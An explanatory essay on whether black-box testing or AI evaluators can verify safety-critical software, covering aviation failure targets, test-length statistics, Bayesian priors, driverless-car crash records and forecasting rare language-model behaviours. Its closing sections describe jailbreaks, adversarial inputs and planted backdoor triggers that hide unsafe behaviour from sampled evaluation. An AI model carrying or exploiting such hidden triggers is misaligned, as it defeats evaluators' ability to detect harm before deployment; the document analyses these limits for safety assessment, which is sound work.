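# Whether black-box testing or evaluation by other AI systems can verify safety-critical software

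## What does it mean to verify safety-critical software?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. Airliners, train brakes, reactor shutdown systems and radiotherapy machines depend on it. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) treats a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for a given use. Risk here combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. Before the software goes into service, its makers have to produce evidence that the risk is below that level, and in many industries a regulator has to accept that evidence.

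Engineers learned to produce such evidence for programs that people wrote line by line from a written specification, and the results have been very good. The committee cites industry figures for 2022 that imply a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before having a fatal accident. Much new software is made differently. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. AI-written code is ordinary source code that an AI model produced. The makers of both often cannot explain them as a programmer explains a program, so the question is whether testing from outside, or examination by other AI systems, could supply the missing evidence.

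### Verification, validation and assurance

Verifying safety-critical software means showing that it meets its specification. For example, an autopilot's altitude-hold mode moves the control surfaces to keep the aircraft at the altitude the pilot selects, such as 30,000 feet. If the specification allows a deviation of 100 feet (an illustrative figure), verification must show that the software keeps the aircraft within that limit. Validation means showing that the requirements are right for real use. This involves checking whether 100 feet keeps the aircraft clear of traffic above and below it, and deciding what the autopilot should do if an altimeter fails. An autopilot can pass verification and still be dangerous because nobody validated its requirements.

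Translating a requirement into a specification is harder than it looks. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) explains that requirements describe the world (aircraft, passengers, other traffic), while specifications describe the machine (sensor readings, commands). Someone who understands both has to show that the specification accurately captures the requirement. People also struggle to write down everything they want, and much of what pilots and designers know goes unrecorded.

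Assurance, the wider term, means justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines that confidence as applying within a defined scope of operation and throughout the system's life. Scope matters in certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but it certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane.

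### The traditional process

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on long experience with critical systems and divide the traditional process into eight steps. For the autopilot, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. The engineers describe the environment: the aircraft and its aerodynamics, the weather, the crew, the sensors and the ways in which sensors fail.
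2. They write system requirements, which state what effect the autopilot must have on that environment (it holds altitude within some range) and leave open how.
3. In hazard analysis they look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as a pitch down that nobody commanded.
4. They write safety requirements. These set acceptable failure rates and call for defence in depth, for example that no single fault may bring about a catastrophe.
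5. In requirements validation they check that the safety requirements eliminate or mitigate every hazard. A new protection can bring new hazards (a fire suppression system may itself fail), so the work goes round until it settles.
6. They write the system specification, which describes how the autopilot is to work. Any hazard that they notice here goes back to the earlier steps.
7. Programmers implement the specification, and verifiers establish that specification and implementation satisfy the safety requirements. The more critical the system, the more independent of the developers the verifiers have to be.
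8. The developers assemble an assurance case, or safety case: a structured argument, with evidence, that all of this suffices. The regulator uses it in deciding whether the aircraft may carry passengers.

Verification in the strict sense is step 7 alone. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure of verification, although the methods are quite elementary, mainly code review, testing and static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it), with very little mathematical proof. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to step 5, often with roots in steps 1 to 4 and in the organisations involved. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the airflow. The developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in that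 single sensor.

This is expert testimony, and Bloomfield and Rushby give no accident-by-accident count. Sorting the accidents by cause also takes some judgement, since almost any misbehaviour in an unforeseen situation can be described as a missing requirement. But if they are even roughly right, a perfect verifier, human or artificial, would not remove the main source of aircraft accidents. The good record of step 7 belongs to software whose makers knew how it worked, so we can't assume the same record for software whose makers don't.

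### How rare a failure has to be

Civil aviation has the best-known numerical limits on the probability of failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on how manufacturers can show compliance with the safety rules for large airplanes, permits lower probabilities for failure conditions with worse consequences.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
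|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane | order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

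A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. If a catastrophic condition occurred at exactly the limit of once per billion hours, the fleet would have roughly a 9 per cent chance of experiencing it at least once. This fits the FAA's description of the target in words, as a condition that nobody expects to occur in the total operational life of all airplanes of the type.

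The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them. So 10⁻⁹ is the limit for one failure condition, not for the whole airplane. Meeting it is not enough, because the FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and it will not accept a calculation of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

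The FAA treats mistakes in requirements, design or code differently. Exhaustive testing once caught them in simple systems, but complex systems have so many states that it is impractical or impossible. Manufacturers may instead use development assurance, which consists of planned activities to find and correct errors. The rigour of these activities depends on how severe the consequences of a malfunction could be. Confidence in complex flight software therefore rests largely on how people specified, built and checked it, rather than on a billion hours of observed operation.

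Outside aviation the targets vary, and many are much weaker. Engineers may state them per demand rather than per hour, which suits a shutdown system that sits idle until an emergency. Many standards also assign systems an integrity level, which sets how rigorous the evidence must be based on the harm a failure could do. In the National Academies committee's examples, traffic lights might need the lowest of four levels and fly-by-wire flight controls the highest. Public tolerance also affects the targets. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that people tolerate deaths caused by autonomous vehicles 100 times less than deaths in accidents that a human driver initiated.

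An assurance case has to establish both how safe a system is and how confident anyone can be in that estimate, because a very low estimated failure rate is of little use without good reason to believe it. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a separate judgement of each. The first might be a probability of failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour, sustained for 20 hours. The second might be a confidence of 95 per cent, which means expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

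### Where learned components break the chain

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, but have to regard learned components as untrusted black boxes. Not knowing how a component works undermines steps 6 and 7.

Verifying safety-critical software begins with its specification. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argues that conventional assurance depends on "actionable" specifications. Such a specification states precisely what must be true when the program finishes, given what was true when it started, and so defines misbehaviour too. Altitude hold has a specification of this kind, but Goodloe asks what would specify a hummingbird for a network that classifies pictures of birds, and the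 only answer is many gigabytes of examples. The National Academies committee also concludes that the training examples are the specification. That specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training examples will get a response between theirs. Testers also need a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a test's output is right or wrong, and they have no written rule from which to build one.

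Trained networks also lack traceability. In a conventional project, engineers trace each requirement through the design to the code that fulfils it. A trained network has no line of code written to satisfy a particular requirement, only numerical parameters, up to billions of them, that an optimisation procedure adjusted. In Goodloe's phrase, "the data is the algorithm". Conventional software can have a similar problem on a smaller scale. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that disabled 8.5 million Windows machines, including many in hospitals and airlines. In Shaw's paraphrase of the company's first account, the code had passed validation in February and the company released only data that night.

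A designer also cannot say why the component works. Engineers discovered that one system for telling bears from dogs was treating snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Its designers had not put that rule in, so no design document would have mentioned it. The committee considers it currently impossible to inspect the internals of a large network for gaps like this.

These problems do not always occur together. If engineers replaced the altitude-hold program with a neural network trained for the same job, they would still have the 100-foot specification and a workable test oracle, but they would lose traceability and explanation. Goodloe cites ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, as a real case in which engineers know how to build the function by conventional means and can therefore write specifications for a learned version. The runway-finding network is harder to verify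 because nobody can write down what a runway looks like in every light and weather.

The National Academies committee describes a 5 per cent error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, as excellent, and compares it with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, since the first figure measures mistakes per picture and the second measures subsystem failures, and a single misread image need not cause a crash. Still, no plausible conversion between the two closes a gap of seven orders of magnitude, and the committee thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot close it. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, also find gaps between the assurance of autonomous AI-based systems and that of conventional safety-critical ones, and propose extensions to existing methods that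 may partly reduce them.

For a general-purpose model, the problem also affects steps 1 to 5, because the developer does not know in what environment or for what purpose other people will use it.

### AI-written code and the view from inside

People can read AI-written code, trace it to requirements, analyse it and test it like any other program, even though the model that wrote it is opaque. If a model wrote the altitude-hold software, the usual methods would still apply to steps 6 and 7.

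Such code doesn't include the reasons for its design. Shaw relays a warning from the researchers Steghöfer and Borg that domain knowledge, design rationale and risk management are never in the code itself. She also reports that several papers at a 2026 conference on software architecture used AI to reconstruct designs from code. The AI mostly recovered the modules and their dependencies but mostly failed to recover the abstractions that had led to them. A reviewer might see that the altitude-hold program discards any altimeter reading that jumps by more than 500 feet in a second, but have no way to tell whether the 500-foot limit came from an analysis of sensor faults or from a pattern in the training data.

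Shaw goes further and holds that because generative AI is statistical, assurance about its results can only be probabilistic. This seems right for the model, since one can say how often its code tends to be correct, but too strong for a particular program. A review or a proof addresses the program's text, which has the same properties whoever or whatever wrote it.

In black-box evaluation, the evaluator judges a system only by its outputs for chosen inputs, as when a simulator feeds sensor readings to an autopilot and records the commands it returns. In white-box evaluation, the evaluator can also inspect the system's internals. These are readable code in a conventional program, and weights and activations in a neural network (the numbers fixed by training, and the numbers the network computes from them for a given input). An evaluator can have access to weights and activations without understanding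 them. Bloomfield and Rushby think that evaluators of learned components must for now rely on black-box methods, such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), which yield "very low confidence". They prefer to put a strongly assured runtime guard around the component. An AI evaluator, meaning an AI system that tests, grades, audits or reviews another system or its code, can use either approach, and its own reliability then becomes part of the evidence.

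Black-box tests, internal inspection, AI evaluators and proofs should each be judged by which claim their evidence supports, about which system in which use, and at what level of confidence. Asking only whether they "can verify" the software is too blunt. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim, which reports what somebody observed, from the useful claim people want to infer from it. For example, somebody might observe that "in 10,000 simulated flights the aircraft never strayed more than 100 feet" and want to conclude that "it will stray less than once in a billion hours of airline service." Inferring the second from the first requires a theory that somebody has to defend.

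## How much testing would show that software is safe enough?

The simplest model for extrapolating from 10,000 simulated flights to a billion hours of service assumes that every test has the same unknown probability p of failure and that the result of one test doesn't affect the others. The probability that n tests all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−np) when p is small.

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that p is below some limit. The test has to be long enough that a system sitting exactly at the limit would probably fail at least once. If the evaluator will tolerate a chance α that such a system gets through without a failure, then e^(−np) = α, and the number of failure-free tests is

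n = ln(1/α) / p

At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3.0. At 99 per cent, ln(1/α) is about 4.6. The formula also works for hours of continuous operation instead of separate tests.

| Limit on failure | Failure-free test at 95% confidence | Failure-free test at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
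| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,300 years) |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (526,000 years) |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft might fly 90 million hours in its lifetime, which is 3 per cent of the three billion hours required. That requirement is a minimum because it assumes no failures during the test. One failure raises the hours needed for 95 per cent confidence from 3.0/p to 4.7/p, where p is the permitted failure rate per hour, and a second raises them to 6.3/p. Many good systems would also fail the test. A system that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing it without a failure.

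The derivation does not depend on how the software works or who wrote it, so the method applies equally to learned components, AI-written code and human-written code. This makes it very attractive when nobody can explain the software.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that classical confidence of 95 per cent means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the system is safe. To calculate that probability, an evaluator has to state what they believed about the failure rate before the test.

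### Waiting for a failure

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a tester would have to wait to see a failure. They took a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 10¹⁰ hours. With one unit on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years. Ten units cut the wait to 114,000 years, and 10,000 units cut it to 114 years. Even then, one failure is too few to estimate the rate well.

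Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of fault-tolerant systems would rarely allow more than ten units on test. Cheap computing has weakened that part of the argument, since a million simulated copies could run three billion hours in about four months. But simulated hours count only as far as the simulator resembles flight, and checking the results can take much longer than producing them. Ashmore's team at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory tested a small control algorithm that could run about a million cases per second on one processor core (*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, 2014). When a test oracle checked the outputs, the rate fell to 320. At ten inputs per second, three billion hours of operation comes to about 10¹⁴ inputs. A 32-core machine could run that many in 39 days without checking the outputs, but would take more than 300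 years if it checked every one.

Reliability growth models do not avoid the need for very long tests. Developers test a program until it fails, fix the bug, test again, and fit a curve to the improvement. The curve lets them estimate the reliability of the latest version without testing that version for long. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data for six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the fall reasonably well. For a system that takes ten inputs a second, the ten-hour target is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the line reaches after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take some 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.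 These estimates assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

Testing first finds the bugs that cause failures most often, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes a command and control system whose mean time to next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 1,054 seconds after 130. Reaching the second figure took nearly twelve times as much total testing time as reaching the first, for a less than fourfold improvement. In a large set of problem reports on IBM systems, about a third of the bugs were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years.

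Littlewood's more serious objection is that a fix may introduce a new bug, and the earlier trend puts no limit on how bad that bug could be. He recommends treating the program as new after each fix and counting only the failure-free operation since then. This defeats the purpose of a growth model, but it's hard to see what else would justify confidence in a safety system that has just been repaired.

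Combining several separately written versions of the software, each with a modest failure rate, does not reduce the required testing to a practical amount either, because Butler and Finelli found no feasible test that could show the versions fail independently.

### Systems that testing can settle

Testing takes much less time for software that acts rarely and can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives ten inputs per second in service, the expected test time for their target is the same 1.14 million years. At one input per hour it falls to 32 years, at one per day to 16 months, and at one per month to 16 days. They did not expect this to help much, since flight controls can't slow down and slower systems usually need longer to process each input.

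Testing is most likely to show that software is safe enough when the software is a protection system. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was originally required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. Showing this by testing takes about 46,000 failure-free demands at 99 per cent confidence. Before any such test, experts judged that the evidence from the development process, testing and static analysis supported only 10⁻³, but a second look at the safety case for the whole plant showed that 10⁻³ was enough. Littlewood reports that engineers carried out a test of this kind after the plant had its licence. For a system like this, testing may be able to show all or nearly all of the reliability that safety requires.

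Ashmore describes some programs small enough to test completely. One that takes three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million, and his 32-core setup could check all of them in under four hours. Monitoring software may have far too many inputs for this, but only a few million that should trigger a "make safe" action. Engineers could test all of those to show that the software never misses a dangerous condition, but they would have to deal with false alarms separately.

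He also argues that even a rough number is better than the usual practice of leaving software out of the calculation. For example, a system might fail if component C fails, or if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail, where B fails with probability 10⁻² and C with probability 10⁻⁵. Engineers who enter an absurdly small figure for A, such as 10⁻³¹, will conclude that C is the weak point. If they can justify only 10⁻² for A, then A and B will both fail with probability 10⁻⁴, and that risk deserves attention first. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is enough for decisions like this.

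IEC 61508, a general industry standard for safety functions that electronics and software carry out, has an annex on judging existing software by its operating history. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) derive the same factors of 3.0 and 4.6 for it, but warn that many developers want to "put in the numbers" without checking that the mathematics applies. It applies only if the failure rate is constant, one run leaves nothing in memory that affects the next, and future inputs have the same distribution as past ones. Users must also have noticed every failure, including any that another fault masked.

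In one example, a client has 100 million failure-free hours on a real-time operating system. Those hours don't establish that the failure rate is below a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, because the operating system retains data between start-up and shut-down. Everything it receives in that time therefore counts as a single input, and the same sequence will almost never occur again. This kind of testing is much better suited to a protection system that returns to a fixed starting state after every demand.

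An image-recognition network with fixed weights and no memory easily meets the memory condition, since the same picture always produces the same output. Independence is harder to satisfy. A camera may supply 1,800 frames during a one-minute approach to a runway in fog, and if the network misreads one frame, it will probably misread the next. The evaluator should therefore count approaches instead of frames, and perhaps should not even count approaches in the same fog bank separately. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for this correlation by adding a second unknown to the coin-toss model, the probability that an execution fails when the previous one has failed. Detecting every failure is even harder for a learned component because there is no test oracle.

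### Starting from prior evidence

Evaluators know something about a flight computer before they test it, and a Bayesian calculation can take account of that knowledge. The evaluator expresses it as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates the prior with the test results.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini used an argument of this kind to show how little a failure-free record proves by itself. Suppose the evaluator starts with no opinion and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run another s hours without one is t / (t + s). A system that has run t hours without failing therefore has only a 50:50 chance of lasting another t, as Littlewood later summarized the result. After a year without failure (8,760 hours), a system would have about a 1 in 877 chance of failing on its next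 ten-hour flight. To bring that chance down to 10⁻⁹, the evaluator would need 10¹⁰ failure-free hours, the same figure Butler and Finelli reached.

Starting with better evidence would help, but the conclusion then depends heavily on the prior. When the data contain few or no failures, two evaluators with slightly different priors can reach very different conclusions, and neither may have much evidence to support their prior. Zhao and colleagues address this with conservative Bayesian inference. The evaluator states only the part of the prior that they can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most ε". The method then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer among all those that fit the statement.

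For a test without failures, their theorem leads to a simple formula. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, a design goal well below the limit p, and let c be the confidence wanted at the end. The number of failure-free tests is

n = ln[(1 − θ)c / (θ(1 − c))] / (p − ε)

If ε is tiny compared with p, an evaluator who starts with 50 per cent confidence and wants 95 per cent needs about 2.9/p tests, almost the same as in the classical calculation. Starting at 90 per cent cuts this to 0.75/p, while starting at 10 per cent raises it to 5.1/p. Good prior evidence can therefore cut testing to a quarter of its length, which may make a test programme affordable. It helps little with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, where a quarter of the classical requirement is still about 85,000 years of testing. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain unattainable.

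The prior also needs evidence to support it. For conventional software, this could be the service record of similar systems that were built and verified in similar ways. Zhao and colleagues expect that the prior for a self-driving car would rest mainly on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. When such a prior shortens the test, much of the assurance comes from knowledge of the design rather than from the test driving.

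### Driverless cars

Road vehicles are the best case for applying the formula to a learned system, because their safety target is less strict than aviation's and they cover many miles. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the limit. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is within that limit, a fleet would have to drive 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death. This would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years.

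Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven about that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and it compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of street in five metropolitan areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
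| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The statistical evidence is strong for all three. Even in the last row, which has the fewest events, there were about 3 crashes when 58 were expected. An exact calculation for 3 events puts the true rate between 0.002 and 0.03 crashes per million miles with 95 per cent confidence, so chance is a very poor explanation of the difference.

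The human benchmark is more open to dispute than the sampling error. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that it includes hardly any driving in snow and does not match Waymo and human driving by time of day. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics object that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so much of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking.

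An outside study of 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 gives some reassurance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that the injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure, but that in Austin the robotaxis crashed 4 per cent more often than people did. It seems fair to conclude that in these cities the cars are in far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver.

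Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to separate fatal crashes from serious ones. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would be enough only if there were no deaths, and Waymo's record includes one. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. At 95 per cent confidence, one death in 271 million miles is compatible with a rate as high as 1.7 per 100 million, which is worse than the national average. That average is a doubtful standard here, since it includes rural roads and freeways.

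Suppose an evaluator was 90 per cent confident before the driving began that the car was at least a hundred times safer than the American average. Zhao and colleagues' formula for conservative Bayesian inference would then require only 69 million miles without a death. After one death, the requirement rises to about 1.6 billion miles if the best rate any car could achieve is 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, their illustrative figure. It rises so much because the evaluator's prior belief allows the car to be almost perfect, and an almost perfect car would hardly ever be in a fatal crash. On the most pessimistic reading of that belief, one death is therefore strong evidence that the car is not a hundred times safer than average. An evaluator who can defend a narrower prior will get a less extreme answer.

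Even this fleet has driven far less than the aviation targets would require. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, 271 million miles takes about 14 million hours. If no failure of a particular kind had occurred in that time, the formula would support an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ such failures per hour. Reaching 10⁻⁹ would take more than 200 times as much driving without one.

### What an update does to the claim

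All these calculations assume that the system stayed the same. Waymo's miles go back to 2019, and self-driving software changes often. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version of the software. Taken strictly, this means that miles driven on earlier releases can't be counted toward a claim about the current one.

Waymo added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. Suppose one version of the software drove all of them. At the human benchmark rate, that distance would result in about ten crashes with serious injury or death, so a quarter with no or almost no such crashes would be good evidence that this version does better. At the national rate, it would result in about half a death, so a quarter without deaths would show almost nothing about fatal crashes. A company with a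 fleet this size could recheck its injury rates after each major release, but not its death rate.

Restarting the test record from zero after a software change is too pessimistic if the change was small and engineers understand it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant when a separate safety subsystem catches most of the learned software's errors. They call this only a first approximation, because retraining changes which errors the subsystem has to catch. For larger changes, they use a joint prior over the old and new failure rates, which lets an evaluator carry over part of the old record if there is an argument that the new version is probably no worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites later work that extends this, as well as a scheme called confidence bootstrapping,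 in which a company first deploys a few vehicles for a limited period and expands only as their safe operation raises the conservative estimate of safety for the next period.

The safety claim then depends mostly on the argument that the new version is no worse than the old one. With AI-written code, a reviewer can compare the two versions line by line and see which functions changed. Retraining a neural network can change millions of weights, and a reviewer can learn very little from those changes about which situations the car will now handle differently. So old mileage is hardest to reuse for the learned component, which is also the part that changes most often.

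New surroundings raise the same difficulty as new software. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites, although the federal data showed no such incidents in Phoenix. Its 271 million miles on city streets could not have shown how the cars would handle construction sites on freeways. Zhao and colleagues also warn against using the falling rate at which human safety drivers take over from test cars as proof of safety. The trend can help a company plan its testing, but using it as proof again means extrapolating from a changing system.

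### Extrapolating rare failures of language models

Language model developers have a similar problem. They may test a chatbot on a few thousand queries and then release it to answer billions, so a dangerous answer that never appeared in testing could appear many times in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) describes an attempt to predict such failures from far fewer queries than the formula would require.

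They get more information from each query than a pass or a fail by estimating its elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a particular piece of text, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word or part of a word. A query that leads to a dangerous answer once in a million attempts would almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but they would still record its probability of one in a million.

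The next step is to look only at the largest of these probabilities. Extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records, describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow with sample size. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities followed a regular trend when plotted on logarithmic scales. They fitted a line to the highest probabilities in the test data and extended it to the number of queries expected in deployment. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times more queries than the test had used.

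A factor of a thousand is a large saving, but it depends on the line continuing. Jones and colleagues say that forecasters should check the fit each time, check whether the test queries represent the extreme end, and attach estimates of uncertainty. They also suggest repeating the measurement during deployment, so that a rise in the highest elicitation probability can warn of the behaviour before it appears. Butler and Finelli's criticism of growth models also applies here, because a model that is accurate where failures are common enough to measure may be wrong where they are rarer.

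An evaluator could apply the same idea to the autopilot by recording the largest deviation from the selected altitude on each of 10,000 flights and extrapolating to estimate the chance of a deviation over 100 feet. The deviations might follow a smooth curve if gusts of wind caused all of them. But if no altimeter failed on any of those flights, the evaluator couldn't use the curve to predict what the autopilot does when one fails.

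## What can testing miss however long it runs?

The formulas for test length are valid only if real inputs have the same distribution as test inputs, as Ladkin and Littlewood warned. Each kind of situation has to come up about as often in testing as in use. Otherwise a longer test gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate under test conditions, not of the rate in use.

Suppose the runway-finding network fails on half of all approaches in falling snow and on no others, and that snow is falling in one test approach in 100,000. Its failure rate in testing is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and it has a 95 per cent chance of completing 10,000 test approaches without a failure. At an airport where snow falls during a tenth of winter landings, it will fail on one winter approach in twenty. Even if testing ran long enough to measure the failure rate under test conditions exactly, that rate would be 10,000 times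 lower than the winter rate at this airport.

A system can behave differently in use than it did in testing because conditions changed, because somebody wanted it to fail, or because it responds to signs that it is being tested.

### Changed conditions

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip. Language models have a similar problem if abusive messages are rare in the test set and some users send almost nothing else.

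When engineers know which conditions matter, they can test those conditions separately. They can often also use a theory to judge how far a result extends. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of crash tests. American regulators crash cars mainly at 35 miles an hour. If a car protects its passengers at that speed, Newton's second law gives good reason to expect it to protect them at lower speeds, where the forces are smaller. Drug researchers similarly use biology and pharmacology to decide which patients can stand in for which others.

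Stanovsky and colleagues argue that deep learning has no such theory, because nobody knows which features of the input a network is responding to. They imagine a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests from children. If every dangerous request in the test set contains the word "help" and no safe one does, a model can pass every test by refusing only requests that contain "help". It will then answer "provide instructions for building a bomb", which doesn't contain the word. Real networks have learned similarly crude shortcuts. Some labelled all sports pictures as tennis, and others answered yes to any question containing "Do you see a".

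They go too far in concluding that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. A random sample of the inputs a system will face predicts its average failure rate without any theory of how the system works. This is why Waymo's injury record on Phoenix streets is good evidence about its injury rate there next month. Evaluators do need a causal theory to extend a result to conditions they didn't sample. In safety work they nearly always want to do this, because the most dangerous situations tend to be rare.

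### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen or altered to make a system fail. An attacker can often compute a change to an image that is too slight for a person to notice but makes a network misclassify it. People also look for "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a chatbot to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

An attacker can supply such an input on purpose, however rarely it would occur by chance. If one image in 10¹⁵ fools the runway network, random testing will almost certainly never find it. But someone who works out the pattern and manages to reproduce it on the ground beside a runway could show it to every aircraft that lands there.

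Evaluators can search for these inputs as an attacker would, and finding one proves that such inputs exist. If they find none, they know only that a search of that kind and length failed. They can't convert this into a probability of failure per flight hour, because attackers don't pick inputs at random. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that criminals still find jailbreaks in chatbots after release, even though developers attack their own chatbots on a massive scale beforehand.

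Attackers exploit conventional software too, but a programmer who finds the faulty line can usually work out which inputs reach it and whether a repair covers them all. Retraining a network on the attacks found so far gives no comparable assurance that it will resist new ones.

### Planted triggers

A trigger, or backdoor, is a feature of the input that switches a system from normal to harmful behaviour. Srivastava calculates how badly one could mislead an evaluator who only samples from a test set. He compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except when the trigger is present. The evaluator has to estimate how much harm the model will do in use. However the evaluator goes about it, the expected error for at least one of the two models will be no less than

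(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

where

- m is the number of test inputs, drawn independently;
- ε is the probability that a test input contains the trigger;
- δ is the probability that an input in real use contains it;
- L is the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that the trigger never appears in the test. If it never appears, both models produce the same record, and the evaluator can only guess between them. Their real risks differ by δL. A guess on the wrong side is off by at least half that difference, and a blind guess is on the wrong side half the time, which gives the factor of one quarter.

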